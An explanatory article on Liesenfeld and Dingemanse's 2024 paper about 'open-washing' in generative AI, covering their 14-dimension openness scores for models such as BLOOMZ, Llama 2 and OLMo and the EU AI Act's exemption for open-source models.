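# "Rethinking open source generative AI": the 2024 paper on open-washing by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse

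## Before the paper: open source, open weights and the word "open-washing" (2009 to 2023)

*Rethinking open source generative AI* is a research paper by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They presented it in June 2024 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Rio de Janeiro. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined 46 text and image generators that their makers describe as open, and found that many of the best-known ones came with little beyond model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. They call this open-washing, which means presenting a product as open while withholding what openness ought to provide.

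### What "open source" means for software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and usually translate it into a form that a machine can run. Companies that sell proprietary software typically ship the runnable program and keep the source code private. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it. An approved licence must allow modification and redistribution, and may not discriminate between users or purposes.

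For a long time, it was easy to tell whether a program was open source, because the only test was whether its source code was available under an OSI-approved licence. This test worked because the source code of an ordinary program contains nearly everything that matters about it. Someone with the source code of a text editor can see what the editor does, repair it and build a working copy on a laptop. A language model has no single text that contains nearly everything that matters about it.

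### The parts of a language model

A language model computes which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In the first and largest stage, their training code processes a very large body of text, the base-model data, and adjusts the model's billions of weights to improve its predictions. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a request. In the second stage, instruction tuning, the developers adjust the weights again, using example requests with good answers, or pairs of answers with a human judgement of which is better. The process therefore involves two sets of data, two sets of weights, the code, and whatever documentation the developers choose to write.

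A maker can publish any of these and withhold the rest. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse illustrate this with BLOOMZ, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Llama 2, from Meta. Both makers called their systems open source. The table gives the paper's findings for the main parts. A model card is a standard short description of a model's design, training and test results, and a data sheet is the equivalent for a dataset.

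| Part | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Scripts for running the model only |
| Base-model data | Detailed documentation | A general reference to "publicly available sources" |
| Base weights | Open download | Download behind a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | xP3, a documented collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons of answers, undisclosed |
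| Tuned weights | Open download | Download on request |
| Documentation | Several preprints and peer-reviewed papers, a model card, a data sheet | One preprint, a minimal model card, no data sheet |

The two systems are similar only in the rows for weights. Llama 2 is an open weight model, which means people can download its weights even if Meta withholds other parts of the system.

With only the weights and enough hardware, outsiders can run a model without sending any text to its maker, and can keep using it if the maker loses interest. They can also tune it for a special purpose at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. But they cannot rebuild the model without the training data and code. They also cannot tell from billions of numbers which books, websites or private records went into the model, so they depend on the company to answer questions about copyright, consent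 and bias in the data. The nearest equivalent in older software is a compiled program without its source code, although a model is much easier to adapt.

When an image generator's training data is open too, outsiders can check what is in it. Researchers who audited LAION, an open collection of images used to train such systems, found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. The risk of such findings may help to explain why companies keep their own datasets closed. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) say the complexity of AI systems, and of the way people develop them, makes it difficult to divide them simply into open and closed.

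### Where the word came from

The word "open-washing" dates from 2009, fifteen years before Liesenfeld and Dingemanse used it in the title of their paper. They don't claim to have coined it. They write of "a strategy known as open-washing" and cite a 2023 preprint on big technology companies.

Michelle Thorne, who worked on internet policy and later at Mozilla, used the word "openwashing" in an account of a discussion evening in Berlin about the meaning of openness. Thorne (2009) derived it from "greenwashing", making a product look better for the environment than it is, and applied it to marketing that "seeks to pitch a product as open, although it is not". Thorne's example was a Coca-Cola campaign with the slogan "Open Happiness". Thorne also noted that the Free Software Foundation maintains the definition of free software but nobody does the same for "openness", a difficulty that has persisted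 since, and wondered what right a small gathering in Berlin had to define it for everyone else. The Open University's *What is openwashing and how can you avoid it* credits Thorne with the first definition its author knows of.

By February 2011, the software industry had started using the word. *Openwashing* (2011), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes companies that release a product as open source, discover that someone else is making money from it, and change the licence to stop them.

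The most often repeated definition of openwashing comes from Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology. Watters posted it on Twitter in 2012, after Blackboard, which sold proprietary teaching software, bought two companies that supported its open source rival Moodle. By this definition, a company openwashes when it uses the appearance of open source and open licensing to market its products while continuing "proprietary practices". In a talk that Hack Education (2014) published two and a half years later, Watters had come to doubt that a stricter definition of "open" would solve the problem, because a project could have all the right licences and still be unjust. Watters's main example was inBloom, a $100 million project to pool American pupils' records. Much of its software was meant to be open source, but this did not address parents' objections to collecting the records at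 all.

The word also spread to government data. The Web Foundation's *Openwashing anyone* (2016) criticized governments that set up a portal with a few datasets, ran some hackathons and called themselves open. In each of these fields, a charge of openwashing needed a standard to judge the product against. Software had the Open Source Definition, but AI still had no such standard in 2023.

### Big companies and "open" AI

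David Gray Widder (then at Carnegie Mellon University), Meredith Whittaker (Signal Foundation) and Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute) wrote the preprint that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite. They were responding to the lobbying over the EU's AI Act, in which many of the loudest calls to exempt open source AI came from large technology companies, the very firms that open AI was supposedly going to challenge.

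Widder, Whittaker and West begin their 2023 preprint, *Open (For Business)*, by describing how loosely the word "open" was used. Llama 2 and the older GPT-Neo were both called open. The non-profit EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo under a standard open source licence, with its weights, details of its training and a public dataset. Meta had released Llama 2 under a licence it wrote itself, which the OSI did not accept as open source, and had said little about the data. They use "openwashing" only in passing, for systems that offer little more than a download or paid online access and that critics would rather call closed.

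Its main argument goes further and holds that most outsiders would lack the means to build a comparable model even if developers published everything. They would still need many specialised chips, and most training ran on CUDA, a proprietary Nvidia framework that works only with Nvidia's processors. Public text collections need long and careful sorting; BigScience drew on 498 datasets for BLOOM, the model underlying BLOOMZ, and filtered them partly by hand. People also have to label data and rate answers, often for low pay. Serving a finished model to the public is expensive too, and one analysts' estimate put the infrastructure that Microsoft would need for ChatGPT in its Bing search engine at $4 billion. Most outsiders can therefore only tune somebody else's model, after its maker has made the decisions that shape it, and Widder and colleagues call the resulting products "barnacles on the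 hull of Big Tech".

The preprint draws on the history of software to explain why a company would give a model away. IBM put a billion dollars into Linux, the open source operating system, partly to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android openly and gained a commanding position in mobile phones. Meta did something similar with PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that because PyTorch had become an industry standard, outside work built with it was easier to fit into Meta's products.

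The evidence for model weights is thinner. It is largely a leaked memo by a Google engineer, written after the first Llama model had spread beyond the researchers to whom Meta had offered it. The engineer called Meta the one clear winner because volunteers were now improving its design for free. This is a competitor's guess, though a plausible one given what Zuckerberg said about PyTorch, and the preprint does not measure how much of the volunteers' work Meta adopted.

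Defenders of open AI reply that openness at least makes systems safer, because outsiders can inspect them. Widder and colleagues accept this in general, but use Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, to argue that inspection needs funding. OpenSSL's code was open to all and protected about two thirds of the world's websites, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed because too few people had time to look. In the preprint, they take no general position for or against openness in AI. They consider the fullest kind of openness necessary for a fair AI market, but far from sufficient.

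Open Future, which campaigns for openness, agreed in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness alone was no "magic bullet" and concluded that governments should invest in public digital infrastructure. Widder, Whittaker and West published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* in November 2024, five months after the Radboud paper, as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They also criticised the opposite use of the label, by people who described "open" AI as a danger to safety in order to shape policy.

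### "Opening up ChatGPT"

The two groups borrowed from each other. Widder and colleagues based part of their account of the label on a survey that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had published a month earlier with Alianda Lopez, also of Radboud.

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse had a practical reason for wanting alternatives to ChatGPT. Scientific results should be repeatable, but a researcher who uses a company's model over the internet depends on the company to keep it running. Their 2023 paper, *Opening up ChatGPT*, gives the example of Codex, a model that OpenAI had offered free of charge since 2021. In early 2023 OpenAI withdrew access with three days' notice, and at least 100 research papers could no longer be reproduced. Language scientists also had a professional interest in the tuning stage, which uses human judgements and gives a chat model much of its persuasiveness, but users of ChatGPT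 could study only the finished result.

The survey covered text generators that combined a large language model with tuning on human feedback and aimed for some degree of openness. It excluded systems as closed as ChatGPT, such as Google's Bard, and products that only forwarded users' text to OpenAI. Fifteen projects remained, nearly all less than six months old. The authors rated each one as open, partly open or closed on 13 features. Five covered the availability of the code and of the data and weights from both training stages. Six covered documentation, which included the licence, and two covered access through a software package and a programming interface. The 2024 paper extended the list to 14 features.

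The two most open projects were xmtf, BigScience's own release built on BLOOMZ and a sister model, and OpenAssistant, for which the non-profit LAION had recruited volunteers to write and rate the tuning data. All fifteen projects were considerably more open than ChatGPT, which disclosed little. At most half of them shared the data from the tuning stage, and none yet had a peer-reviewed paper.

Many of the smaller projects had tuned a base model from another developer, so they could not document its training data even if they wanted to. Reusing other developers' work also complicated licensing. Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT had produced by talking to itself, was for research only. The survey found that the Falcon models had been trained on it, although their maker advertised them for commercial use. Users could not tell this from the licence on the final product.

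In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues criticized OpenAI for openness "in name only", but did not use the word "open-washing". Because any such survey goes out of date within weeks, they also put the ratings online as a public leaderboard, which went live in July 2023 and accepted contributions from outsiders.

The printed survey covers models only up to June of that year, so it does not include Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 in July, in the same week as the Eindhoven conference where the survey appeared, and announced it as "the next generation of our open source large language model". The Radboud group then assessed it against its list of features, and the right-hand column of the table above shows the results. Apart from the weights, the group judged Llama 2 closed in almost every respect.

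## The 2024 survey: how models were scored and which came first and last

For the 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse tripled the size of their survey. They assessed 40 text generators and, for the first time, 6 image generators. They also scored two closed OpenAI systems, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, to show what the bottom of the scale looks like.

### How the survey worked

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for text generators whose makers advertise them as open source, and included some that their makers call simply "open". They wanted both well-known systems and small projects by little-known teams. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe the systems on their list and are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

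Liesenfeld and Dingemanse used only information that a system's makers had published themselves, such as documentation, preprints and source code. The survey therefore measures disclosure. They did not retrain any models to check whether the published material was sufficient.

Anyone could contribute through the public repository that Liesenfeld and colleagues had set up for the 2023 survey, where each system has its own file. A contributor edits or adds a file, marks each openness dimension as open, partial or closed, and links to the evidence. A domain expert reviews the submission before it goes online. Readers can then check the evidence for any mark and dispute the mark. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider this an advantage over a Stanford University transparency index because, they write, outsiders cannot contest that index's individual data points.

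### The 14 dimensions, applied to BLOOMZ and Llama 2

The 14 openness dimensions fall into three groups: the availability of code, data and weights; documentation; and access, which includes the licence. Each dimension has its own test. For example, base-model data is open if outsiders can inspect all of it, partial if they can inspect some, and closed if they can inspect none. API access, which lets other programs send requests to a model, is open if anyone can use it without restriction, partial if the maker charges for it or limits who may use it, and closed if there is no API.

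The licence test is more lenient than the OSI's. A system fully passes if every part has either an OSI-approved licence or a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which forbids certain harmful uses. A RAIL licence cannot meet the Open Source Definition, which does not allow restrictions on what a system is used for. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept it because they think it may suit any system that carries more than minimal risk.

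The table shows the scores for the paper's example on all 14 tests, where 1 means open, 0.5 partial and 0 closed. The scores come from a version of the group's public leaderboard slightly later than the paper.

| Group | Dimension | What earns a full mark | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | All source code for data processing and training | 1 | 0 |
| | Base-model data | All of it open to inspection | 1 | 0 |
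| | Base weights | Weights shared, training procedure open to inspection | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Tuning data | All of it open to inspection | 1 | 0 |
| | Tuned weights | Fully open to inspection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Documentation | Code documentation | Comprehensive, for all components | 1 | 0 |
| | Architecture | Full account of the design and training setup | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Preprint | Archived, and covers all parts of the system | 1 | 0.5 |
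| | Peer-reviewed paper | Covers data, training and tuning | 1 | 0 |
| | Model card | Comprehensive | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Data sheet | Comprehensive on how the data was collected and sorted | 1 | 0 |
| Access | Package | Versioned release in a public software repository | 0 | 0 |
| | API | Unrestricted use | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Licence | OSI-approved or RAIL for the whole system | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | **3** |

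Llama 2 gets no full marks. It gets half marks for its weights, which are restricted, and for its preprint and model card, which give little detail. It also gets half marks for its architecture, which is described in pieces across the preprint and several company web pages, and for its API, which requires users to sign up.

One of BLOOMZ's peer-reviewed papers explains the tuning, and another estimates the carbon footprint of the training, which very few developers of large language models had put through scientific review. Outsiders could use the model through Petals, an open API, but that service has since paused, according to the European Open Source AI Index, the leaderboard's successor. BLOOMZ scores zero only for the software package, which Meta does not offer for Llama 2 either.

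BigScience and Meta both use their licences to restrict harmful uses. BigScience's RAIL licence requires people who publish a model's output to state clearly that a machine wrote it, while Meta's licence only forbids them to present it as human work. A company can therefore publish Llama 2's text without a label and let readers assume a person wrote it.

BLOOMZ's two half marks, for licensing and for its tuned weights, are inconsistent with the paper's text. BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, and the weights under RAIL, a combination that fully meets the paper's licensing criteria. Dingemanse (2024) compared the two models again in a guide published that October and noted that neither is entirely under an OSI-approved licence. The half mark for licensing probably reflects that narrower standard. The half mark for the tuned weights is harder to explain,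 because the paper describes them as openly available. With full marks on both dimensions, BLOOMZ would have 13 points and would overtake the model in first place.

### First and last

That model is OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research non-profit. It scored 12.5 out of 14, losing one point for having no peer-reviewed paper and half a point for its API. The next table gives the leaderboard's openness scores for selected text generators, with their marks for the two sets of training data.

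| Model | Maker | Score | Base-model data | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | 12.5 | Open | Open |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | 12 | Open | Open |
| AmberChat | LLM360 | 10 | Open | Open |
| Open Assistant | LAION | 9.5 | Open | Open |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Tsinghua University | 9.5 | Closed | Closed |
| Phi 3 Instruct | Microsoft | 6 | Closed | Closed |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | Mistral | 5.5 | Closed | Closed |
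| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral | 4 | Closed | Closed |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | Google | 3.5 | Closed | Closed |
| Orca 2 | Microsoft | 3.5 | Closed | Closed |
| Command R+ | Cohere | 3 | Closed | Open |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 3 | Closed | Closed |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 2.5 | Closed | Closed |
| Solar 70B | Upstage | 2 | Closed | Closed |
| Xwin-LM | Xwin-LM | 1 | Closed | Closed |
| ChatGPT (reference) | OpenAI | 0.5 | Closed | Closed |

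By this time the leaderboard had grown to 45 text generators, but its marks agree closely with two accounts of the paper's results. *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also ranks OLMo first, with 12 open marks and one partial, and reports no open marks for Llama 2 or Llama 3. *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, a *Nature* article by Gibney (2024), gives the marks of six models on five dimensions, and 29 of those 30 marks match the leaderboard. The exception is Gemma's mark for its preprint, which is closed in the article and partial on the leaderboard, a difference of half a point.

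Liesenfeld and Dingemanse place Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral in the lower ranks. This matches the leaderboard, except that Microsoft's Phi 3 is near the middle. Roughly the bottom third of the systems on the paper's list offer weights and little else, and some of these are barely more open than ChatGPT, which gets half a point for a preprint. Mistral 7B does better than the Llama models because its weights, licence and API all earn full marks, but Mistral discloses no more than Meta about training data.

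Google told Gibney that it was "precise about the language" and called Gemma open, not open source. That distinction answers a charge of misusing the OSI's term, but it doesn't change Gemma's score. Microsoft also said it tried to be precise about what it made available. Meta did not reply.

Dingemanse told Gibney the researchers were surprised that small teams with modest means were the ones to "go the extra mile". But small teams were not always open. The makers of Solar 70B and Xwin-LM, the lowest-ranked models, had tuned Llama 2, whose base-model data was undisclosed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also found that some smaller developers had stopped building their own models and now adapted Meta's or Mistral's.

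Training data and peer-reviewed papers were the scarcest items. On the leaderboard, 10 of the 45 text generators have full marks for base-model data and 24 have none. Only BLOOMZ and OpenChat 3.5 have full marks for a peer-reviewed paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that blog posts with selected test results, or company preprints with little detail, had largely replaced such papers.

### Image generators

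Most image generators do not go through instruction tuning, so the dimensions for tuning data and tuned weights do not apply to them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced these with watermarking, which means hiding a signal in a picture so that software can recognise it as synthetic, and prompt moderation, which means blocking certain requests. Both dimensions measure disclosure, so a maker that says it uses no watermark gets a full mark, while one that does not say whether it uses one loses points.

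Stable Diffusion, by Stability AI, Runway and a research group at the University of Munich, was by far the most open of the six image generators surveyed. The DeepLearning.AI summary reports that it was fully open on availability and documentation and partially open on access. Some of the other five build on it, and some offer only weights. DALL-E was closed in every category. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that the field is small because few image datasets are available. Six systems are too few to support much of a general conclusion.

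Makers of image generators often chose RAIL licences, while makers of text generators mostly preferred classic open source licences such as Apache 2.0, which do not restrict use. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. They think the audits of LAION's image collection may have made developers more aware of possible harm, and they note that a copyright violation is easier to pinpoint in a picture than in text.

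### Composite and gradient openness

The results support the paper's central idea that openness in generative AI is composite and gradient. In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Liesenfeld explains that openness is composite because it has several elements, and gradient because it comes in degrees. Llama 2's weights, for example, are one element among many. They are less available than BLOOMZ's base weights because of Meta's request form, but far more available than ChatGPT's.

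This view allows for positions between two extremes that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse see in the public debate. One is sharing every component and dataset, which companies dismiss as unrealistic. The other is "homeopathic openness", in which a developer releases only the weights. The researchers argue that companies present this second extreme as the only practical choice, even though systems such as BLOOMZ show that a developer can be much more open.

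A table of 14 marks per system is unwieldy, however, and a regulator or a buyer may need a simpler answer. The paper describes four ways to reduce the table, each of which discards information:

- **A weighted sum.** Each mark is multiplied by a weight and the results are added up: score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₄m₁₄, where m is 0, 0.5 or 1. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse set every weight to 1, so the maximum is 14.
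- **Bands.** The range of scores is cut into classes, like the EU's energy labels for household appliances.
- **A cutoff.** Every system above a certain score is open and every system below it is closed.
- **A single feature.** One dimension, such as the licence or the weights, decides the matter.

A cutoff for calling systems open makes small differences in score look large. If 7 of the 14 points were enough, 16 of the 45 text generators on the leaderboard would qualify. If a system needed more than 7, only 13 would qualify, because three have exactly 7.

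Which single feature is used to judge openness matters even more. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that almost half of all text generators look open if only the weights count, but only a handful do if instruction tuning decides. On the leaderboard, 24 of 45 are fully open on base weights, which supports the first figure. More than a handful, 16, have full marks for tuning data, but only eight have full marks for both sets of training data. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one contributor warned against judging by the licence, because Mistral can put its weights under Apache 2.0 and benefit from the label without releasing the data and code behind them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call the single-feature approach one of the most effective methods of open-washing.

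### What the total hides

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's total scores can also be misleading. Open Assistant and OpenChat 3.5 both score 9.5, yet Open Assistant has full marks for both sets of training data and OpenChat has none for either. OpenChat makes up the difference with higher marks for its tuned weights, preprint and peer-reviewed paper. Part of the gap in data comes from the base models. LAION built Open Assistant on Pythia, which has open training data, while the OpenChat team started from Mistral 7B.

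Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that a user who cares most about data might give it more weight. If both data dimensions count double, the maximum rises to 16. Open Assistant then has 11.5 points, while OpenChat stays at 9.5 and drops from joint fourth place to ninth. The top three keep their order, and Llama 2 stays at 3 points. The survey's main contrast, between a few thoroughly documented systems and the big companies' models, therefore does not depend on equal weights, but the order of the systems in between partly does.

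Equal weights are still a questionable choice. A software package, which is mostly a convenience for programmers, counts as much as all of the base model's training data. The dimensions also overlap. A company that withholds its code usually loses a second point because there is no code to document. The point for peer review puts new models at a disadvantage, since review takes time.

### How reliable the marks are

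Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not report how often two reviewers working separately would give a system the same marks. The leaderboard suggests that reviewers would sometimes disagree. Five of its projects, Vicuna, Koala, Stanford Alpaca, StableVicuna and WizardLM-7B, build on Meta's first LLaMA model. For base weights, Vicuna has a full mark, WizardLM-7B has zero and the other three have half. For base-model data, three have half a mark and two have none. The contributors may have relied on what each project published about LLaMA, but the weights and data came from the same source. The projects that build on Llama 2 have consistent marks in both categories.

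Reviewers also seem to have applied some tests loosely. According to the paper, base weights earn a full mark only if outsiders can fully inspect the training procedure. Mistral 7B has that full mark, although its code is only partly open and its training data is closed. Differences of a point or less between neighbours in the ranking therefore mean little, but the gap of more than nine points between BLOOMZ and Llama 3 is much too large for such errors to explain.

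Training data is the dimension Liesenfeld and Dingemanse care about most, and they describe their own check of it as "only scraping the surface". They write that even the most open developers tend to describe their data instead of sharing it directly, sometimes because of other people's licences. A model can therefore get full marks for a good description of data that its developers haven't shared. These descriptions often leave out how the developers cleaned the data and used it in training. Some models also learn in several rounds or from conversations with users, which makes the data still harder to trace.

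Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that some datasets shouldn't be published immediately. A large collection of images may contain pictures of child sexual abuse, so they want experts to examine it privately before any release. They don't accept this as a general excuse for secrecy, especially from companies that advertise a finished product as open source.

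## The argument about incentives, and what the EU law became

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also tried to explain why companies advertise openness while withholding most of what went into a model. They warned that the EU's AI Act was about to give companies another reason to do so.

### What companies gain from the label

Calling a model open takes little effort and brings good publicity. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe a pattern they call "release by blogpost", in which a company first presents a model in a blog post or press release that praises its openness. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi introduced Falcon as the "top-ranked open-source AI model", and Mistral wrote "we have the best open source models". Meta made the strongest claims. It announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023 and presented Llama 3 in April 2024 as "the next generation of our state-of-the-art open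 source large language model". *Wired* and *Fortune* repeated the term in headlines about Llama 3, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse take as evidence that the strategy works.

The blog posts usually include a table that compares the model's test scores with those of a few competitors. The company picks the tests and the competitors, and no reviewer checks the choice, although the table looks like one from a scientific paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this way of releasing models "little more than pseudoscience". That is too harsh on the scores themselves, since anyone who downloads the weights can rerun the tests. But outsiders cannot find out how the company made the model, or whether the test questions were in its training data.

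Companies also benefit from keeping their training data secret. A company that lists its sources makes it easier for authors and publishers to bring copyright claims, for competitors to build a similar model and for researchers to criticise the data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider Meta's vague statement about the sources of Llama 2's data "clearly designed to minimise legal exposure".

### The legal reward in the draft AI Act

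Companies could already have both the publicity and the secrecy, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, added a legal reward. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from the draft of February 2024. It required makers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, including large language models) to keep technical documentation of how they had trained and tested each model, but exempted makers who released a model under a free and open licence.

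According to the paper, these makers would instead face a much vaguer duty to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The AI Office, a new body within the European Commission, would write the template. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby hard over the template, and that the meaning of "sufficiently detailed" would become "a million dollar question".

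Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected the same pressure on the definition of open source. If the licence alone decides whether a model counts as open source, lobbyists have a "single pressure point". A company can try to get its own licence accepted, or it can put a standard open source licence on the weights and withhold everything else. They therefore wanted regulators to judge openness on many dimensions, so that a company could not qualify by being open only on the easiest one.

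The paper cites fair trade coffee as a precedent. Fair trade began as a grassroots movement to get small farmers and labourers better terms in world markets. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted the label and turned it into a marketing tool. The paper quotes the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, who found that this kind of takeover happens "primarily on the terrain of standards", as companies that have joined a scheme weaken its conditions. The comparison is not exact, because in early 2024 there was no agreed standard for open AI for companies to weaken, and they simply used the term. But the Act was going to create a standard, and the coffee example is a reasonable warning about what could happen to it.

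Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think that open-washing harms three groups. Small developers of fully open models find it harder to attract funding when a large company gets the same credit for being much less open. Researchers can no longer assume that they can take apart and modify a model that its maker calls open source. The public gets an impressive product without the means to understand it. The paper gives no figures on funding, and its evidence of harm to small developers is indirect. Some of them had switched to adapting Meta's or Mistral's models, but free weights also save a developer the cost of training, which could explain the switch without open-washing.

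### What the Act says

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, the same month Liesenfeld and Dingemanse presented their paper. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and makers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The exemption they had warned about is now Article 53(2), and a related clause in Article 54 lifts one more duty. The table is based on the description of the duties in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

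| Duty | Whom it mainly serves | Other models | Exempt open source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on design, training, data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Required | Lifted |
| Provide information on capabilities, limits and training data | Firms that build the model into their own products | Required | Lifted |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | The authorities | Required | Lifted |
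| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Copyright holders | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | The public | Required | Required |

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so companies cannot use it for their very largest models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Makers of these models have all five duties whatever the licence, and must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

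For other models, the maker must use a free and open source licence and publish the weights and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. These conditions cover only a few of the survey's 14 openness dimensions and do not require the training code, either set of training data, or a scientific paper. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, a model released in this way should be considered to have "high levels of transparency and openness".

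Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had feared such a rule. A new model released on the same terms as Mistral 7B, which scored 5.5 out of 14 in the survey, would probably qualify for the exemption. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance that an open source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", and gives this as the reason makers of open models must still publish a summary and have a copyright policy.

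### Which licences qualify

That guidance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), appeared on 18 July 2025. It does not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it. By this reading, a licence is free and open source only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines list four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

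- a limit to research or other non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its parts
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for certain uses
- restrictions that begin once a company has more than a certain number of users

Meta's licence for Llama 2 has a restriction of the last kind. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that companies with 700 million or more monthly users must ask Meta for a licence. The guidelines' rules on open source do not name Llama, but a model with this term would not be exempt. Meta can still call Llama open source in its publicity, because the guidelines concern only duties under the Act.

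Other features of Meta's releases could be a problem. The Commission treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the maker uses the data only to keep the model secure. Meta's request form for the Llama 2 weights might fail this test, depending on how Meta uses the details people enter. A contributor to a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* pointed out that the terms for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, exclude Europeans. A licence that denies people in the EU the right to use a model can hardly be free and open source under EU law.

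The Commission is more lenient about safety. It allows a licence to forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular users. The survey similarly accepted Responsible AI Licences, although it is unclear from the guidelines whether those licences are narrow enough.

Three months before the guidelines came out, the Open Source Initiative's letter to the Commission, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), raised the consequences of false labels for enforcement. Whether or not the letter had any influence, the Commission did not weaken the licence standard to suit Meta, although the coffee comparison would have suggested that it would. The weakness is in the Act itself, which requires very little besides the licence and the weights.

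### The template, the 2026 amendments and enforcement

The Commission published the template for the summary of training content on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had offered their list of dimensions as building blocks for such a template. However, their paper misleadingly presents the summary as something that makers of open models would provide *instead* of technical documentation. Article 53 lists both duties for every maker, and the exemption for open models removes only the documentation. A company therefore cannot avoid publishing the summary, or replace fuller public disclosure with it, by calling its model open.

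In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says the law's main effect is to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. The exemption still has its 2024 wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a company to correct a problem, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that wrongly treats its model as exempt, and so fails to keep the documentation, risks such a fine.

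Firms that build on other companies' models can also report violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for them. These firms lose information when a maker claims the exemption, so they have a reason to check whether the claim is justified.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, infers that the AI Office now expects them to have their documentation ready. The office still prefers to start with voluntary talks and, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, plans to use its formal powers when those fail. It may also be short of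 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

### How much the exemption explains

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that open source status lets a company escape technical documentation and "the attendant scientific and legal scrutiny". This is plausible for legal scrutiny but not for scientific scrutiny, because scientists would not have seen the documentation anyway. Makers of closed models give it to the authorities on request, and the Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential. The public learns more about an exempt model than about a closed one, since the exempt model's maker has to publish the weights and a description of the architecture.

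The paper also overstates the burden a company could escape. It lists conformity assessments and human oversight among the requirements for makers of general-purpose models, but in the adopted Act these requirements apply to high-risk systems.

A firm that builds a product on an exempt model can read the public summary of the training content, but it has no right to the separate documentation that makers of non-exempt models must give such firms. That documentation also covers how the maker selected and prepared the data. The AI Office can still ask the maker of an exempt model questions, but the maker does not have to keep the answers on file.

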